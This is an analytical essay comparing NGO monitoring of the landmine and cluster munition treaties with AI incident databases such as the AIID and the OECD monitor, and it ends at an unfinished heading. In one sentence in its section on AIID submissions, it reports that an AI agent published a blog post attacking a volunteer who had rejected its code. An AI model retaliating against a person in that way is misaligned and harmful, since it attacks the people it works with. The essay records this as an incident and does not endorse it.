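# What makes independent monitoring of AI harms credible and influential: lessons from NGO monitoring of weapons treaties

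## The landmine monitors and the AI incident databases

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (the Monitor) reports every year on how governments deal with antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) run it, but governments have come to treat its reports as the standard record of who is complying with the treaties on those weapons. AI incident databases, which are newer, are public collections of cases in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or a facial recognition match leading police to arrest an innocent person. Several exist, but none has anything like the Monitor's standing.

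Neither the landmine monitors nor the AI incident databases can compel anyone to grant access or hand over documents. They gather information from outside, mostly from public sources, and publish it about parties that may well resent it. The Landmine Monitor has done this since 1999, long enough to show which parts of its work led people to believe its reports and which led governments to act on them.

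### A treaty without inspectors

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes close, sometimes decades after soldiers laid it. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of these mines. It also obliges each state party (a state legally bound by the treaty) to destroy its stockpile and clear its mined land by fixed deadlines. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. China, Russia and the United States have not joined. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left, and 162 countries now belong, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

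The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectorate. Trevor Findlay, then director of VERTIC, a London centre that studies treaty verification, noted in the UN disarmament research institute's journal, *Disarmament Forum* (1999), that the word "verification" does not appear in the treaty. The ban on chemical weapons has a permanent corps of inspectors, and the ban on nuclear tests has its own monitoring system. The Mine Ban Treaty relies instead on two articles. Under one of them, Article 7, each state party reports yearly on its own stockpiles, mined areas and related matters, and the UN passes the reports on to the other members.

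Article 8 covers suspected cheating. Any state party may send another a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaint can go to a meeting of the states parties. A special meeting requires a third of them to agree within 14 days, and it convenes up to 14 days after that. A majority at the meeting can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, who must give at least 72 hours' notice. Findlay pointed out that the two 14-day periods give a violator four weeks to hide the evidence. Findlay also thought that such missions would rarely, if ever, happen, because without routine inspections, asking for one amounts to an accusation.

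The landmine treaty's thin verification provisions were a compromise. Austria's first draft, written in February 1997, had none, partly to keep the text short and quick to negotiate. Germany wanted the usual arms-control verification measures, while Mexico wanted none. Many developing countries saw verification as a Western preoccupation, and governments were already paying for two new verification bodies. Many NGOs were also willing to give up strict verification to get a treaty sooner, although the main campaign's draft would have let expert teams check alleged violations. The final text left a good deal of room for others to monitor compliance.

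### Why the campaign built its own monitor

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992, and the coalition shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. The ICBL says on the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor website that governments already relied on its information while they were negotiating the landmine ban treaty. In June 1998, after the treaty was signed but before it took effect, the coalition agreed to set up Landmine Monitor. Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, one of the founding NGOs, explained why in a 1999 issue of a UN journal. They welcomed the states' own reports under Article 7 but argued that someone independent also had to report and evaluate.

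The campaigners had no method at first. That September, 150 of them met in Dublin to study how others monitored human rights in Angola, the peace accord in Northern Ireland, nuclear disarmament and the treaties on women and children, among other subjects. No single model fitted, but according to Goose and Wareham, the campaigners came away with a set of common tools. From these they built a network of researchers, a central database and an annual report.

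The first report came out on 3 May 1999 in Maputo, Mozambique, timed to coincide with the first meeting of the states parties. It ran to 1,100 pages, drew on more than eighty researchers in over 100 countries, and covered every country in the world, including those that had refused to sign. In the same issue, Jody Williams described reports released when the governments meet as a powerful tool for keeping up pressure.

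The Monitor took its present name when it added cluster munitions to its work. Its parent has been the ICBL-CMC since 2011, when the ICBL merged with the Cluster Munition Coalition. It now publishes country profiles and two yearly global reports, one on landmines and one on cluster munitions. The mine report, still called *Landmine Monitor*, covers treaty violations, contaminated land, deaths and injuries, clearance, help for survivors, and funding. A committee of NGOs, editors and campaign staff reviews the text before publication.

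### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

The preface to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) states that the Monitor "is not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime", yet the preceding paragraph credits it with putting "civil society-based verification" into practice. These statements are hard to reconcile without distinguishing monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is collecting and publishing information on conduct or harm over time. Verification is testing whether a particular claim or declaration is true. Enforcement is making a violator stop or penalizing it.

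The Monitor's first report named Senegal as one of three countries that had laid mines in 1998 after signing the treaty, and Turkey as one of the governments outside the treaty that had apparently laid mines that year. Both denied it after publication. Naming these countries was monitoring, but settling the dispute would have required a kind of verification that the Monitor has no right to demand, because no government has to let its researchers onto a base or into an archive. Getting anyone to stop laying mines would have been up to other governments.

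The Monitor checks claims before publishing them, which is some verification in the everyday sense, but it has no legal power to compel cooperation. Findlay saw a compensating advantage in this, because a body with no official status can publicly name a suspected violator much more easily than a treaty secretariat can.

The summary of *What if No one's Watching* (Wareham, 2006) describes the Monitor as widely accepted as the standard reference on landmines by governments, international organisations and campaigners. Wareham coordinated the Monitor's research from 1999 to 2005, so this is an insider's account, and the Monitor's description of itself as the "de facto" monitoring regime for the treaty is no more neutral. A better sign of its standing is that the UN's disarmament research institute regularly hosts the launch of its reports, according to the host of the launch recorded in UNOG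 Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). A UN body would probably not keep hosting launches for findings that its member governments thought worthless.

### Four AI trackers, three collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started it with the backing of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. It was modeled on aviation, where US airlines must report accidents to a federal regulator and engineers learn from the records. No similar system existed for AI. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, the launch announcement, states the purpose: "Avoiding repeated AI failures requires making past failures known."

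The AIID's founders wanted to help AI builders avoid repeating mistakes, whereas the ICBL's campaigners wanted to hold governments to a promise. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the database's main intended users as corporate product managers, risk officers and engineers, and argues that these origins encourage an emphasis on technical causes of failure. The archive was not mainly designed to show who was responsible.

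A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), with engineers and other support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. Much of the world's best-known archive of AI failures depends on one person's reading. The database's "about" page lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents. All the anonymous contributors together come next, with 156.

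An AIID entry consists of reports and an incident record. The reports are news articles or other source documents, which the archive stores with their full text. The editors write the incident record, which includes a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the system, its alleged developer and deployer, and the people harmed or nearly harmed. Ten articles about one crash should make one incident with ten reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the record sets out publicly documented allegations and that the editors do not rule on whether each one is true.

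Charlie Pownall started the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, and it has since become an open public-interest resource. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) reported that the repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and described a group of over 25 volunteers developing a better way to classify them. The repository's scope is wider than the AIID's because it includes controversies as well as incidents, and covers technologies other than AI. Each row in its spreadsheet lists a title, type, year, country, sector, operator and purpose, among other things, and links to a longer account on the AIAAIC website, according to Jeremy Singer-Vine's description in beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies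 initiative*.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (the OECD monitor), public since 2023, is a project of an intergovernmental organisation, mostly of rich countries, rather than a civil-society body. The OECD's expert group on AI incidents develops it with support from a private foundation. Software does the work that editors do at the AIID. A commercial news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant material. Another model uses three leading articles to write each entry, which includes a title and summary, the type and severity of harm, the country, and who was affected.

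The OECD monitor is far larger than the archives compiled by hand. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, against 1,460 incidents in the AIID. But the OECD does not independently verify the accuracy of the news it collects, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

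The MIT AI Incident Tracker, from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds ratings to the AIID's incidents and gathers none of its own. A language-model system built and run by Arcola AI reads the AIID's reports, labels each incident by the kind of risk and its cause, and scores its severity from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic" in each of 13 categories of harm. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* advises readers to treat the resulting patterns as indicative only. The ratings may be useful, but the tracker lacks any case the AIID has missed, and anyone who cites both for the same incident is citing one source twice.

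A weaker form of the same problem affects the other three. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and describes all three sources as drawing on publicly available news media. One newspaper story can therefore produce an entry in each, so three matching entries may be no better evidence than the story itself.

### Independent, credible, influential

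People tend to run these three words together when they praise a monitor. They need separate tests.

A monitor is independent if nobody whose conduct it reports on can decide what it publishes. Readers can judge this from its funding, its board, and what happens when a subject of a report complains. Independence does not require neutrality. The ICBL has always been open about wanting every antipersonnel mine destroyed. AIAAIC, which Influence (2021) described as independent and nonpartisan, also campaigns for openness about AI systems. The OECD monitor is a harder case because member governments use AI themselves, though its automatic process probably gives them fewer chances to pressure an editor.

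A monitor is credible if informed readers, including hostile ones, have good reason to accept its factual claims. Even a popular monitor meets this standard only if its claims hold up when checked and it discloses enough of its sources and methods for anyone to check them.

A monitor has influence when somebody acts differently because of what it published. For example, a government might destroy its stockpile sooner, or a company might withdraw a product. Citations are weak evidence of influence, because officials can quote a report without changing what they do.

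A monitor can have one of these qualities without the others. It can be believed but ignored. The five European states that left the Mine Ban Treaty cited regional security as their reason, and did not have to dispute any casualty figures. A monitor can also be cited when its figures are wrong. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* concludes that this probably affects the incident counts, so a total quoted in a speech and attributed to the OECD may include some incidents several times.

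### How far the comparison goes

Mines are physical objects banned by a treaty, which makes monitoring them much simpler than it may look. Findlay observed that one newly planted mine, outside the few permitted uses, is a violation, and nobody has to show that it hurt anyone. Findlay also judged mines much better suited to NGO monitoring than chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Monitor therefore succeeded in conditions that were favourable even by the standards of arms control.

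AI is a general technology in lawful use, so finding a chatbot in a hospital does not show that anything is wrong. An AIID editor has to identify a specific harm or near harm and then judge whether it would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Landmine monitors do not have to make that causal judgment when they find a mine in a field. AI databases also have no fixed list of parties to watch. The Monitor can write a page on every country, including those where nothing happened, so a clean record carries some information. No AI database can list all the deployments that went well, and a company's absence from the AIID may mean only that no journalist investigated it.

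The Monitor tracks whether states keep their promises, but it also records the people killed and injured by mines and other leftover explosives, whether or not anyone has breached a treaty. For example, it counts casualties in Myanmar, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. This half of its work is close to what the AI databases attempt, so its methods for recording casualties may carry over to AI more readily than its methods for judging compliance.

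## The rules and definitions that conduct is judged by

An outsider can check compliance with most of the Mine Ban Treaty's duties by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the army laid mines or still had them in its depots after the deadline. The AI incident databases instead use definitions of harm, which determine which events they record but not whether anyone broke a rule.

### Duties with dates

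The treaty's formal name, which begins *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, lists its main bans. Under Article 1, each state party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do any of these things. Article 4 gives each state four years to destroy its stockpiles, and Article 5 gives it ten to clear mined land. Both periods begin when the treaty enters into force for that state, so anyone can work out its deadlines.

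Greece had to destroy its stockpile of antipersonnel landmines by 1 March 2008, and Ukraine by 1 June 2010. Both still have mines, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines states plainly in *Landmine Monitor 2025* that they are violating Article 4 of the Mine Ban Treaty. It did not have to show that either government acted in bad faith. According to Human Rights Watch, Ukraine had some six million Soviet-made PFM mines, which contain a toxic liquid explosive and are extremely dangerous to destroy. That helps explain Ukraine's delay, but Article 4 makes no exception for technical difficulty.

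By the end of 2004, only Turkmenistan and Djibouti had missed their four-year deadlines for destroying stockpiles, Djibouti by two days, according to Mary Wareham's chapter in Borrie and Martin Randin's *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2006). Human Rights Watch, which helps research and edit the Monitor's reports, argued in a 2019 review that such a record would have been "highly unlikely" without the deadline. That is probably right, but destroying stockpiles was one of the easier things the treaty required. Most armies burned or blew up their mines in the open, and governments had disposed of more than 12 million before the treaty took effect.

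Clearance is slower, and the treaty allows for that. A state party can ask the other members for up to ten more years, and can then ask again. *Landmine Monitor 2025* lists 32 countries with clearance deadlines still running, 26 of which have been clearing mines for 20 years or more. A country can therefore still have minefields 25 years after joining and be in full compliance. To assess such a country usefully, the Monitor has to check whether it has a plan and is following it. By October 2025, 13 states had asked for extensions that year, and all but Argentina had included a multi-year work plan.

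The duty to help survivors is even vaguer. Article 6 requires help only from states "in a position to do so". Wareham writes that donor governments had balked at an open-ended obligation, so negotiators added qualifiers such as "where feasible". The Monitor can report that international funding earmarked for victims fell by 23% in 2024, to $36.4 million, but it cannot say which government broke the treaty by giving too little, because no government agreed to a particular share.

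### Words the treaty left open

Even the core bans contain terms that states read differently. Article 1 forbids a state party to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, which is awkward for governments whose troops fight beside an ally outside the treaty. The wording leaves unclear whether their officers may help plan an operation in which the ally lays mines, or whether their soldiers may stand guard while the ally's engineers lay them.

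Australia was operating alongside the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its national declaration and part of its domestic law seemed to permit "indirect support", including security for the personnel of a non-member engaged in banned activities. Zimbabwe had joined a military operation with Congolese forces that used mines, and its law may have protected anyone whose conduct fell short of "active participation". The campaign asked Zimbabwe what "active participation" meant and raised its concerns with Australia, but as of 2006 neither had changed its law. The Monitor did put other governments on record. It identified 36 states parties that had declared they would not take part in planning or carrying out mine use in joint operations, and according to Wareham no other publication collected these declarations in detail.

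The second dispute is about mines meant for vehicles. Article 2 defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". An antivehicle mine does not become an antipersonnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off when someone tampers with it or otherwise *intentionally* disturbs it. But some antivehicle mines have fuses or devices so sensitive that a person could set them off by accident. The ICBL argues that any mine which explodes from an innocent act is an antipersonnel mine, whatever its makers call it. Most governments were reluctant to report what they had done about such mines. By 2006 the ICBL feared that some treaty members were destroying them as illegal while others kept them for future use or export.

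Article 3 lets a state party keep some mines for training and for developing clearance techniques, but no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary". The treaty gives no figure, but most states parties agreed, during the negotiations and in later meetings, that this meant hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands. The campaign used that informal limit to press the countries furthest above it, Ecuador and Turkmenistan, and both gave way.

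Even a simple count needs a definition of what is being counted. Turkmenistan declared 69,200 retained mines, then agreed to destroy them all after criticism from the ICBL and other states parties, and invited campaigners to watch. The campaigners learned that the true number was 572,200, because most of the mines were air-delivered and Turkmenistan had counted the containers instead of the mines inside.

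Pressure on states to reduce their retained mines seems to have kept working. Human Rights Watch counted at least 37 states parties with more than 1,000 retained mines in 2019, while *Landmine Monitor 2025* reports 23. The campaign also now asks governments what they do with their retained mines, rather than how many they keep. Human Rights Watch argues that if a state has never used its retained mines for training or research, they are in essence a stockpile.

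The campaign probably did better with retained mines than with fuses because it could rank governments by how many mines they kept. Human Rights Watch reports that dozens of them saw a place near the top of the list as bad publicity and cut their holdings. Nobody can rank governments by how they interpret the word "intentionally". No official ruling settled any of these arguments either, since by 2019 no state party had used the formal compliance procedure in Article 8. The Monitor had no authority to settle them, but it could ask each government for its interpretation and publish the answer, which at least made it harder for a government to change its interpretation quietly later.

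The same organisation collects these interpretations and campaigns for the strictest of them, so readers should distinguish its factual claims from its legal ones. Dates and stock figures show that Greece missed its deadline, but whether Ukraine can suspend the treaty is a legal question. Ukraine gave formal notice in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation during its war with Russia, and UN News (2025) reported that the Monitor disputes its right to do so. The treaty's wording favours the Monitor's view. Article 1 applies "under any circumstances", and the withdrawal clause keeps a state that is at war bound by the treaty until the fighting ends, which would make little sense if that state could simply suspend it. This is still an interpretation of the text, and Ukraine's government disagrees with it.

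### What the AI trackers count

The AI Incident Database defines an *incident* as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". An *issue* is a harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected, such as a weakness that researchers have shown in theory but no attacker has exploited. A *variant* is a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms.

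Atherton and McGregor tell editors to decide whether a system was "implicated" with a but-for test, judging whether the harm would probably have happened without it. The AI does not have to be the only cause or the main one. Deliberate misuse counts, so a deepfake used in a fraud qualifies even if the software worked as designed. But the AI has to be part of how the harm came about, so if a company's AI project exposes employee data through ordinary faults in access control, the event is out of scope.

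The but-for test works well for a self-driving car that hits a cyclist, but it is harder to apply when AI does something a person could easily have done. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email might have written much the same email without it, and an editor who took the test literally would have to exclude the case. As people use AI for more routine work, more cases will probably be like this.

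The AIID counts a chain of events as a near harm if it could readily have caused harm but something *outside the system* stopped it. If a factory robot starts to move dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. It usually isn't one if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. The threshold for actual harm is fairly low, and an unjustified account suspension can meet it. But even thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not count as an incident unless the outage had some serious consequence.

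The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It therefore classes a near miss as a hazard, while the AIID counts it as an incident, which is one reason their totals are not directly comparable.

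The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of 13 types of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and harm to human rights. Ten of the types come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT group added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true). Each type has five severity levels, and one incident can score on several types. The lowest level, "Negligible", covers both slight harm and no reported harm of that type.

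### Three events compared

Three cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a customer's grandson in trouble, and a bank employee stops the transfer. In the second, a chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it. In the third, an automated hiring tool marks down older applicants slightly, at many employers, for years.

| Event | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
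|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scam, stopped by a bank employee | Incident (near harm) | Probably a hazard | Rated, with financial loss probably "Negligible" |
| Wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on | Usually an issue or a product error | A hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm, otherwise irrelevant | Absent |
| Hiring tool that slowly disadvantages many people | Incident if someone can trace the decisions, otherwise an issue | Fits the definition of an incident, but needs news coverage | Rated only if the AIID has an incident |

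The scam counts as a near harm in the AIID because the bank employee is not part of the voice-cloning system. If the software had refused to copy the voice, there would probably be no record. Under the OECD's definition, the lost savings are only a potential harm, but an account of the customer's distress might make the event an incident.

Whether a chatbot's error counts as an incident depends on what people do with the output. Atherton and McGregor give the example of invented legal citations, which are normally not an incident if a lawyer spots them in a private draft but are one if the lawyer files them in court. This rule is sensible for an archive of harm, but it means that the AIID cannot show how often chatbots get things wrong.

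The hiring tool is the hardest case and may well be the most harmful of the three. An AIID editor can open a record if a source identifies a particular deployment and the people it rejected, as a class action might. A study that finds only a statistical gap between age groups counts as an issue. The OECD's definition is wider and covers a "series of events", but its monitor groups news articles about events, and a small bias over several years may never be reported in the news. MIT's tracker rates individual incidents and, according to its documentation, does not capture diffuse harms such as job losses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* finds that news-based databases generally over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones.

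Mines also do slow damage, as when a family cannot farm its land for twenty years because it may be mined. The Monitor tracks this separately from casualties, by the area of contaminated land, and reports that states parties released about 1,115 square kilometres of such land in 2024. AI trackers could similarly measure biased hiring or lost jobs as rates across a whole population instead of listing events. Broadening the definition of an incident to cover everything would probably make the existing lists harder to interpret.

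### Recording harm and judging compliance

A monitor needs an event, a victim and a cause to record a harm, but to judge compliance it needs a rule, a party bound by that rule, and evidence of what the party did. The Monitor does both, and the results often differ. Myanmar had 2,029 recorded casualties in 2024, more than any other country, and its army lays mines, but it has not violated the Mine Ban Treaty because it never joined. Greece is violating the treaty as long as it keeps its old mines in storage, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If a mine from an old war kills a farmer in a country with an approved extension to its clearance deadline, the Monitor records the casualty, but the country has not missed its deadline.

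A state's compliance can also change while its mines stay where they are. At the time of *Landmine Monitor 2025*, Finland was one of two states parties that each retained more than 12,000 mines, and it was fair to ask under Article 3 why it kept so many. Finland has since withdrawn, as The Diplomatic Insight reported in 2026, so Article 3 no longer binds it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025 and lists new use, production and acquisition of mines as contributing causes. Nobody could calculate a compliance rate from that figure, because it covers countries that violated the treaty as well as countries that never joined it.

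The AIID does only the first of the two jobs. Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" does not mean the developer acted unlawfully, or that anyone has proved a technical defect. If a court or regulator finds a violation, the editors can state the finding outright. Otherwise they write "allegedly" or "reportedly". Laws on AI exist, including some narrow duties to report incidents, but the editors do not judge companies against them.

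This gives an AI database a weaker case against a company than the Monitor has against a state. The Monitor can tell Greece that it promised to finish by March 2008 and did not. An AIID editor can show that a particular company's product was involved in a harmful incident, but the company can reply that it broke no rule. Readers may still treat a long list of incidents as proof of wrongdoing, though a company may have a long list only because it sells many products.

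### Holding AI companies to their own promises

Some researchers and campaign groups have tried to close this gap by judging companies against their own promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

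The study measures disclosure because outsiders can see only what companies disclose. A company that scores zero here may protect its weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps for good reason. The Mine Ban Treaty avoids much of this problem by making disclosure itself a duty. A government that files no Article 7 report has broken the treaty, whatever is in its depots. The White House commitments contained no comparable duty to report on each promise, so outsiders could not tell from a company's silence whether it had kept one.

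The vague wording of the promises is also a problem. Companies agreed to "invest in" cybersecurity, which probably every large technology company already does. The researchers had to decide how much investment was enough when they wrote the rubric, so a company with a poor score can object that it never agreed to their definition. The ICBL has the same difficulty with "assist" in the landmine treaty, but that treaty's central obligation is a firm ban, and such terms are peripheral to it.

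The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced a better model. Companies there promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project, a non-profit that watches AI companies, set up a public tracker for the promise, and several signatories had published nothing when the Paris summit opened. Because the promise specified a document and a date, this could be established without a rubric, though judging the quality of the published frameworks is less straightforward.

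Even a precise promise is weaker than a treaty duty because it is easier to get out of. A state that wants to leave the Mine Ban Treaty has to give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the other members. Five states have now done this, but they had to do it in public. A company can rewrite its safety policy without notice, and a tracker that has not saved the old version may be unable to prove that the promise ever existed. A tracker based only on promises also rewards companies that make none, since they have nothing to break. The Monitor handles the equivalent problem by reporting on non-members under the same headings as members, without calling their conduct a violation. AI trackers could similarly report on every large developer against one common list, while clearly marking which items each company had agreed to.

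## Finding cases in public sources and through local researchers

Monitors have to find cases before they can apply a treaty rule or a definition of an incident. The Landmine Monitor had researchers in the countries concerned who could ask people directly. The AI trackers mostly collect what others have already published, so their contents depend heavily on what reporters, judges and social media users write down.

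### How the Monitor gathers its material

In the Monitor's early years, the work usually began with a researcher who lived in the country. Mary Wareham, writing in Borrie and Martin Randin, says the people these researchers interviewed included mine survivors and their families, witnesses, refugees, diplomats, UN officials, NGO staff, and soldiers and rebels who asked for anonymity. The researchers also used press reports, parliamentary hearings and other people's investigations, and they asked ministries for their Article 7 reports.

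Some finds came from material that others had seen too. In February 2001 the Nigerian army said that it had used up most of its antipersonnel mines in the civil war and destroyed the rest soon afterwards. A year later an ammunition depot in Lagos caught fire, and in May 2002 the treaty's members watched a presentation about it that included photographs of the wreckage. The Monitor's staff recognised antipersonnel mines in the photographs, remembered what the army had said, and asked Nigeria to explain. In 2004 Nigeria declared a stockpile of 3,364 mines.

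The researchers also kept simple databases of casualties, which Wareham says helped them analyse evidence of mine use. For example, if people start stepping on mines along a path that villagers have used safely for years, somebody may have laid new ones.

Local researchers usually understood the landmine problem in their own country better than a visitor would, and most worked on several reports in a row, which gave them time to build up contacts. But their educational backgrounds varied widely, most did not speak English as a first language, and the editors had less than three months to turn their work into a uniform account of every country in the world. Most of the researchers were also campaigners for the mine ban, so an official might reasonably have wondered whether they were asking as researchers or as campaigners.

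### From 110 researchers to just over a dozen

In 2004, the Monitor had its largest network up to that time, with 110 researchers from 93 countries contributing to its publications. By 2025, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, "more than a dozen" researchers covered more than 30 countries with help from campaigners. The two figures may count somewhat different kinds of contributor, but this is very unlikely to explain so large a fall.

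The editors now do much of the research themselves. A team of 12 spent January to October 2025 gathering information, updating country profiles and drafting the global report. Six worked on contamination, casualties and related subjects, five on the ban, and one on funding. They rely a good deal on questionnaires. For the 2025 report's section on teaching people to avoid mines, respondents included the head of risk education at Libya's mine action centre, a manager in Syria for the clearance charity MAG, and the chief of the UN's mine programme in Western Sahara.

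Questionnaires are probably an efficient way to collect figures that organisations already keep. But the people who answer often run the programmes they describe, so they have some reason to be favourable. A questionnaire sent to a mine action centre is also unlikely to reach a farmer who saw soldiers digging at night. With fewer local researchers, the Monitor has fewer people who might hear about that farmer.

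The process is slow. In 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* covered 40 countries and noted that some annual reports had yet to arrive. The fuller total for 2025 came out only on 24 November 2026, when Human Rights Watch publicised it. An injury in January 2025 therefore took about 22 months to appear in that total. This delay is tolerable for landmines, because the treaty's deadlines run for years and its members meet once a year, but in that time a company may have withdrawn or replaced an AI model several times.

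### Keeping researchers out of war zones

The Monitor runs some field missions, but it does not send researchers into danger or report from war zones. The obvious reason is safety, and a local researcher also has to go on living in the country afterwards, perhaps under the army or armed group that laid the mines.

Wareham thought that this restriction hindered the Monitor fairly little, because aid groups, journalists and modern communications in most conflicts had made it difficult for anyone to lay mines entirely unnoticed. As of 2006 the Monitor had sent no investigators to Darfur, in western Sudan, because none of the many available sources had reported evidence or even allegations of mine use there.

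That reasoning is sound where there are many observers, but much weaker in a war that few outsiders can reach, where a lack of reports may only mean that nobody was there to write them. This matters more now than in 2006. *Landmine Monitor 2025* attributes the recent rise in casualties mainly to new contamination from conflict, especially in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine. In such places the Monitor has to depend on refugees, the press and other organisations for much of the information it most wants.

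### The AI Incident Database: submissions and searches

Anyone can submit an incident report to the AI Incident Database. Its *Apps and Summaries* page lists a submission form and a view for reviewing submissions. But the editors, especially Daniel Atherton, do most of the collecting.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviews the 109 incident records added between February and April 2026. The largest group, with 22 records, was fraud using fake video, images or voices. Next were political misinformation with 16, exposed private data or copied identities with 12, and sexual fakes and harassment with 11. Only seven records concerned physical accidents and similar events, such as a navigation system sending a double-decker bus under a low bridge in Washington state, which injured seven people.

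Atherton had spent part of those months searching news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. The finds included a fake video of an Albanian emergency doctor selling a "miracle" cream and another that misused the identity of the footballer Luka Modrić. Nine of the 22 records in the largest category, fraud, came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. The batch might have looked quite different if Atherton had searched Indonesian or Nigerian media instead.

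The delays vary widely. The same batch includes an incident from 11 February 2026, in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. It also includes the Modrić video from 2023 and a 2022 operation in which a surgical navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance and the patient had a stroke. The surgical case took about four years to reach the archive.

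The AIID is therefore good at finding harms that have an identifiable victim and that somebody wanted to publish a story about, including old cases that an editor goes back to find. It tends to miss harms that nobody reported, or that only a local outlet covered in a language no editor has searched. Changes in its intake over time are also hard to interpret. Atherton's roundups cover 101 record numbers for August to October 2025, 108 for the next three months, and 148 for May to July 2026. The rise to 148 could reflect more incidents or more hours of searching.

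### The OECD monitor: sorting the world's news

The OECD monitor starts with Event Registry, the commercial service that groups news articles into events. According to the OECD, the monitor retrieves only events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. It might therefore miss a story that describes an unfair hiring tool only as "software".

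A small language model then discards events whose summaries seem irrelevant. A larger model classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, and the system does the same for the individual articles. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event takes their label, so an "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. Finally, the software compares each new entry with the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and a model determines whether any of them belong together.

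The OECD monitor runs this process daily on events from the previous one to four days, which makes it by far the fastest of the established trackers. Its methodology page gives the average output as about 10 incidents or hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

Automatic collection also reaches places that an editor might not think to search. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries. Those dated 4 and 5 December covered a student in South Korea who cheated in exams with a hidden camera and AI, a Vietnamese business owner accused of using ChatGPT to copy a designer's patterns, and a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped. The monitor classed the Taiwanese case as an incident although the intended victim lost no money, which fits poorly with the OECD's own definition of an incident.

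Over the same two days, the list of hazards gained entries that recorded only warnings about AI from prominent people: the head of Britain's MI6, Bill Gates and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic. Two more entries described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which reports blamed on fears that AI would break its encryption. A human editor would probably have merged those two and might well have left out the warnings.

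This speed also means entries on slow-moving stories can lack the best evidence. A court case, an official inquiry or a gradual build-up of complaints may produce that evidence months after the first article, well after the monitor's four-day limit for adding to an entry.

### Screenshots of disobedient agents

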